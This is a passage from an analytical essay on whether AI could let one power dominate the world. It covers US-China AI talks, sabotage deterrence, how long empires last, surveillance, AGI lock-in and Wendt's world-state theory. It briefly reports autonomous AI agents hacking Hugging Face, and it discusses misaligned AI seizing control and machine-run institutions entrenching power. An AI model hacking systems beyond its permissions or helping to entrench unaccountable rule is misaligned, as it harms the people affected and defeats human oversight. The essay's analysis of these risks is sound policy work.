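If rivals developed AI jointly, neither would have a lead for the other to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international AI laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN and reminiscent of the Baruch Plan, but note that policymakers have shown less interest in it. A partner could also leave with a copy of the model. To prevent this and rule out secret projects elsewhere, the laboratory would need wide powers of inspection. If it had those powers everywhere, it would be close to becoming a singleton, though one created by agreement among several governments.

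### What governments had done by late 2026

American policy was closest to Aschenbrenner's view. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump asked AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States would stay ahead of China. He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

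The two governments had held talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

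Talks resumed in 2026. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep them under human control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

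Such a channel could prevent one of the more likely accidents under MAIM. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government might reasonably have taken it for American sabotage. A prompt warning could help if the Chinese government believed it, but a state that really had sabotaged its rival could use the same channel to call the attack an accident.

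The channel between Washington and Beijing may not be working yet. On 5 December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called for a hotline between the West and China because one side could mistake a technical fault for a deliberate act. Neither Washington nor Beijing had announced by then whether their own channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

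Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said this would not affect the competition for supremacy. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both sides keep to it, it does little to protect a weaker state from domination, because a president could personally order a disarming strike and still comply.

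### Delay, war or shared control

Past sabotage has mostly delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that ended only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium but did not stop it. If a leader made one serious bid for dominance each year for ten years, and its rivals had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each bid, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of defeating all ten. Sabotage might preserve a world of several powers for years, which could be long enough for the others to catch up, but it would be a poor way to do so permanently.

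Rivals seem much less likely to attack a nuclear-armed leader openly than to interfere with it secretly. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no bomb and was far weaker than the United States. War becomes more likely if a rival learns of the leader's breakthrough late and quieter methods have already failed. Its government might then reason as Japan's did in 1941, though both sides could now destroy each other's cities.

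Fear can also lead to agreements. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests. In 1972 they limited missile defences so that each would remain open to retaliation. These agreements regulated the rivalry without putting either country's weapons under a common authority. Mutual sabotage seems more likely to lead to a similar agreement on AI, with inspections and limits on the largest projects, than to a joint laboratory.

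Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch for AI projects. If the United States and China shared control of it, neither could easily dominate the other. If it covered research everywhere, the two could also stop any third country from catching up.

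## Could imposed rule over the whole world last?

Qin finished conquering China in 221 BC, and its dynasty fell fifteen years later. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and a court faction forged his last orders so that a weak younger son would succeed him. The next year, floods delayed about 900 conscripts bound for a frontier post. According to the Han historian Sima Qian, the penalty for arriving late was death, so their leaders decided that rebellion was no more dangerous. The revolt spread through the kingdoms that Qin had abolished. By 202 BC one of the rebels had reunited the country. His Han dynasty kept much of Qin's system of government and lasted about four centuries.

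A power that conquered the world could lose it in the same way, without any foreign enemy. But its fall might not bring back a world of many states, because a new ruler could take over the whole empire, as the Han did.

### Why large empires decline

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant objected to a universal monarchy, meaning one state that absorbs all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though they might fight, and thought that differences of language and religion would keep peoples apart.

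Distance is a much smaller obstacle now than it was in 1795, when a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta. Kant's point about language and religion is less dated. Translation software may help a government give orders in another language, but it does not make people happier to have foreign rulers.

A simple budget illustrates Gilpin's point that dominance becomes harder to pay for even after an empire stops growing. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on protection, 70% on consumption and 20% on investment. Rivals then copy its weapons, so it needs to spend 20% on protection to be as safe as before. If its citizens refuse to consume less, investment falls to 10%. The economy then grows more slowly, which makes the next rise in military spending harder to afford.

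The historian Paul Kennedy called a related problem "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A state takes on commitments while it is strong, and still has to defend them after other economies have grown faster than its own. Kennedy warned that this was happening to the United States. But the Soviet Union collapsed four years later, leaving the United States with fewer enemies to defend against.

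Much of this reasoning assumes that the ruling state has rivals. A state that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to overtake its economy or copy its weapons. It would still have to pay for police, officials and garrisons, and its subjects could still copy the weapons.

In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, described the United States and China as two AI empires on which other countries depend for models and chips. In Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a partial Chinese translation, they argue that empires rarely fall simply because a challenger attacks. More often, holding a large domain exhausts their resources, the consent of the people they govern or the loyalty of their elites. They also argue that a great power can combine any two of technological leadership, global commitments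 and generous welfare, but can hardly afford all three.

The essay particularly emphasises debt. In 2024 the United States paid about 881 billion dollars in interest and spent about 874 billion on defence, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). On present trends, interest payments will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt does not crush a government that issues the currency it borrows in. He thinks the essay confuses financial claims with the real resources a country can devote to military or civilian use.

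British history partly supports Watt. Huxiu puts British government debt at about 249 per cent of national income in 1945, shortly before most of the empire broke away. But the debt had been around 200 per cent after the Napoleonic wars, and the empire then grew for a century. In 1945 Britain also owed large sums abroad and depended on the United States, which had little wish to preserve the empire. A world ruler would have no foreign creditors. It would be limited by its supply of electricity, machines and reliable officials, but if its economy grew as fast as Davidson thinks possible, even these limits might not constrain it for long.

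Ferguson et al. describe four ways an AI empire could decline: a challenger could overtake it, it could exhaust itself, its innovation could stagnate, or its own people could rebel. Conquering the world would remove the first risk and make stagnation less dangerous, since no competitor would be moving ahead. Exhaustion and rebellion would remain possible, although Britain's exhaustion came largely from fighting Germany, and a world ruler would have no such rival.

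Many other causes of collapse do not require an enemy. According to Ikenberry's (2026) review of *Goliath's Curse*, the causes that the risk analyst Luke Kemp found in the history of large hierarchical states include inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership, as well as territorial overreach.

### How long empires have lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) used Taagepera's data to analyse 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so an old empire was no more likely to end in a given year than a new one. Arbesman estimated an empire's chance of ending at slightly under half a per cent a year (a rate of 0.46 per century). At that rate, half of all empires end within about 150 years, one in ten reaches 500 years, and one in a hundred reaches 1,000.

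Two other curves fitted the data better, but Arbesman chose the exponential because it needs only one number. Such curves are hard to tell apart with only 41 cases. Research on a larger set of states, described on Resilience, a website on social and environmental change, found that a state's risk of ending rose with age for about two centuries and then stayed high. This suggests that problems accumulate over time, as Gilpin would expect. The dates are also uncertain, because many empires faded instead of ending in a particular year. Taagepera's curve for the western Roman Empire, which Chase-Dunn and Zhai reproduce, shows the empire shrinking slowly for four centuries before it suddenly collapsed.

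All these empires had neighbours that could attack them. A world government would have none, so it might last longer than their average. If foreign attack accounted for half the yearly risk of collapse, removing it would raise the average lifetime from about 220 years to about 435. If it accounted for three quarters, the average would rise to about 870. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a world government would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a seventh of Arbesman's figure.

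Foreign enemies can lengthen an empire's life as well as shorten it, though these calculations include only the second effect. A common danger gives generals and provincial lords a reason to stay loyal and taxpayers a reason to pay. An empire can also live partly off outsiders. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, whose comparison of thirty empires Chase-Dunn and Zhai summarise, distinguishes between empires that drew their wealth mainly from their own people and those that took it from others. Empires that began on the margins and learned to live off their own people grew larger and lasted longer. A world ruler would have to live off its own people from the start, since it would have no foreigners to plunder.

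Succession is dangerous with or without foreigners. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, which gives an average reign of about fourteen years. A dynasty that lasts three centuries therefore has about 21 successions. If each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking up the state, the state has a 34 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.95²¹).

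### Surveillance and the loss of outside examples

Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it exists. With no outside rivals, it would face only internal challenges. Surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let it stop these before they became serious. Reliable lie detection, for example, would help a ruler find a plot among their own generals. Bostrom also mentions that cryptography could work against centralised control by letting people communicate in secret.

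Surveillance has not been enough to keep a government in power in the past. East Germany had about 16 million people in 1989, and its secret police had some 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers. The police knew a great deal about the opposition. But Hungary had opened its border, thousands of East Germans were leaving, and the Soviet Union would not send troops to save the government. When about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig that October, the security forces did not shoot. Bostrom's argument therefore requires a ruler that can act on what it learns, with enforcers who obey. Machines might serve as those enforcers, and people under a world government would have no other country to flee to.

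The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have seldom fallen to revolts by their own people. Hitler's fell because it lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese governments became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because the next leaders had less faith in the system. Caplan considered succession the main weakness of such governments. Medicine that greatly extended a dictator's life would postpone the problem, and better personality tests might help a ruler choose a loyal successor.

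Caplan also thought that a totalitarian world government would be more stable than a totalitarian country. Soviet leaders could see that people in the West were richer, and they needed modern technology to keep up with Western armies. A world government would have no richer neighbours to be compared with and no rival armies to match, so it could accept poverty in order to keep control. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

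Foreign examples may matter less than Caplan supposed. China's leaders in 1978 knew that Japan was rich, but they also remembered the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of their own people. A government can discover that its policies have failed without looking abroad. Its leaders can also fight over power without doubting the system, as the court did after the First Emperor's death. Caplan's argument is strongest for a ruler that can both hide its failures and control who succeeds it.

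### An institution run by machines

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI, even without superintelligence, would make it possible to build an institution that pursued fixed aims for millions of years. They do not say how likely anyone is to build one.

The institution would first have to preserve its aims. Later readers of a written constitution argue about what its drafters meant. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that understood the original aims and ask it about each new case. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind accurate, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

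The institution would also have to keep acting on those aims. Human officials have interests of their own, and they age and die, but AI systems could do every job instead. If learning from experience gradually changed the systems' values, the institution could reset them, or start a fresh copy of the original mind to judge important decisions. Several copies could also vote. If each of eleven copies made a wrong judgement 10 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies shared, and copies of one mind would probably share many.

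Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and the others assume that it already has uncontested economic and military dominance, so it could build far more loyal AI systems than any opponent. It would watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength or settling in space beyond its reach. They think it could leave much of the rest of life alone.

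The argument depends heavily on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its designers intend. Developers have not solved it. If they never do and keep building more powerful systems, AI with other aims will probably take control. The conqueror would then lose power, but the world might still have a single ruler.

A second difficulty is that fixed aims have to apply to a changing world. An AI system told to preserve democracy would have to decide, for instance, whether a million copies of one artificial mind should each have a vote. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a very cautious institution could avoid such questions by halting philosophy, or even technological progress. That might keep its aims intact, but if it stopped technological progress too early, it could not leave the Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

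The claim about millions of years also goes far beyond the historical record. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's yearly risk of collapse would have to be below about 0.7 in a million, some 6,600 times lower than the risk Arbesman found. The case rests on listing the known causes of collapse and showing that AGI could remove each of them. If the list omitted one cause with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the institution would last about 100,000 years on average, which is still far longer than the lifetime of anyone living under it.

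A conqueror would also start in a weaker position than the institution in the argument, which either has the support of most of the world's powers or already dominates them. Right after a conquest, some weapons would probably still be unaccounted for, and many officials would be waiting for a chance to change sides. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that several technologies for making institutions last could arrive close together after AI begins to speed up research. If so, the conqueror might have to survive only a few dangerous years. If the technologies arrived a century after the conquest, a revolt or a struggle over succession could end the conqueror's regime first.

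Those few years would include a dispute over whom the machines should obey. An army of machines might obey a president, a party or a constitution, and whoever controlled the instructions could remove everyone else from power. A new world ruler's most dangerous rivals might therefore be the people who helped it win.

### Why Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) also expects a single world state, but one that its people accept as legitimate rather than one imposed by conquest. He guesses that it will emerge within 100 to 200 years, although he says his argument does not depend on the date.

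The argument starts from what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to treat them as persons in their own right, and will fight for this if they do not get it. When two sides recognise each other, they begin to think of themselves as members of one group. Hegel thought this process could join individuals into a state but not join states together.

Wendt thinks Hegel stopped too soon because he did not foresee modern weapons. States under anarchy fear one another, so they keep developing more destructive weapons, until war does more damage than they can tolerate. Even a strong state then has to take weaker ones seriously. Modern technology also makes it possible to organise a much larger state than Kant could have imagined. Wendt describes five stages, each breaking down and leading to the next.

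1. In a system of states, countries do not accept one another's right to exist, and any of them may try to conquer the rest.
2. In a society of states, they recognise one another's sovereignty but still regard war as a legitimate way to settle disputes.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, but they have no duty to protect one another from a state that breaks the rules.
4. Under collective security, they treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each can still withdraw.
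5. In a world state, they give up the right to withdraw, and a common authority controls the legitimate use of force.

Countries could still exist in the last stage. Wendt allows for national armies and a good deal of self-government, provided the common authority can command a joint response to threats.

Wendt considers a world empire unstable because it denies recognition to the people it conquers, who would keep struggling until they got it. The end of the European colonial empires fits this view well, since Indians and Algerians wanted recognition, which better roads or hospitals could not give them.

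However, a decisive technological lead would weaken this mechanism. In Wendt's account, the strong come to recognise the weak partly because fighting them becomes too dangerous. A power that could disarm everyone else and patrol their streets with machines would face much less danger. Its subjects might resent it for centuries and still have no way to make it change. Wendt gives a good reason to expect resistance, but resistance brings down a government only if it does more harm than the government is willing to bear.

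### Objections to Wendt's teleology

Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains events by the end towards which a process tends. Most social scientists instead explain events by what came before them. He gives the example of a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. In the same way, governments may not want a world state, but the structure of anarchy pushes them towards one.

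Biologists know how puppies develop because they have watched many of them grow up, but the world has only one international system, and nobody has seen another reach maturity. Wendt's theory is also very hard to test. He accepts that progress may stop for long periods, so a century without any would not count against the theory. A war that destroyed civilisation might not count against it either, because it could be treated as the equivalent of the puppy's death.

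The political scientist Vaughn Shannon criticized the argument from within Wendt's own school, constructivism, which holds that states' ideas and choices help shape the international system. In Shannon and Wendt (2005), *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, which prints the criticism with a reply, Shannon argues that a world state is therefore possible but not inevitable. Wendt had already written in 2003 that human choices matter on every path to a world state, but in his view they affect how and how quickly it forms, not whether it does. That gives choice a rather small role, and it is hard to see why governments that can delay a world state for a century could not delay it forever.

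Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish scholar of world politics, is more sympathetic. In *Emergence of World Statehood*, he credits Wendt with a dynamic account of how a wider community might form and finds the story about recognition instructive. But he thinks it is unclear what kind of claim the story is and how anyone could know it is true.

Over the past eighty years, colonial peoples who sought recognition usually founded their own states, which increased the number of countries instead of reducing it. Wendt can reply that these peoples were joining his society of states, the second stage, and that they could keep their countries in the fifth. But a country that has fought for its independence may be especially unwilling to give up the right to withdraw.

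### Force, consent and hegemony

Wendt's world state would be closer to a federation than an empire. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him something of an outlier, since almost no one else in the academic debate supports a world government with the coercive, centralised authority of a modern state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that some scholars imagine a formal world state while others prefer a much looser system.

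A federation that states join by consent begins with large advantages over a conqueror. Its members' own officials carry out its decisions, and most people have no reason to fight it. Its weakness is that members may want to leave. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, which they could not use while Moscow was strong. In 1991 they left, and the union ended. The United States kept its southern states only by fighting a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. A world federation might have to do the same to survive, and it would then look very much like an empire to the members trying to leave.

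Hegemony is cheaper than either, because other countries go on governing themselves. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt observe that the most durable empires relied on informal co-operation with local elites, while those that depended heavily on violence seldom lasted. But hegemony also lets other governments keep their laboratories, officials and usually their armies. Suppose each of 190 governments has one chance in 10,000 each year of secretly building a weapon that would free it from the hegemon. The chance that at least one succeeds within a century would then be about 85 per cent. Direct rule might make secret programmes rarer, but it would give far more people a reason to start one.

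An alliance can turn into imposed rule, and imposed rule can turn into shared citizenship. Around 470 BC the island of Naxos tried to leave an alliance that Athens had formed against Persia, and Athens besieged it and forced it to stay. The alliance gradually became an Athenian empire. Rome's Italian allies rebelled in 91 BC, largely because they wanted citizenship, and Rome won the war partly by granting it to those who stayed loyal or laid down their arms. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla made nearly all free people in the empire citizens. Rome had needed the Italians as soldiers, and it continued to need provincials to fight and pay taxes. A ruler whose machines did the fighting and the work would have less reason to offer its subjects citizenship.
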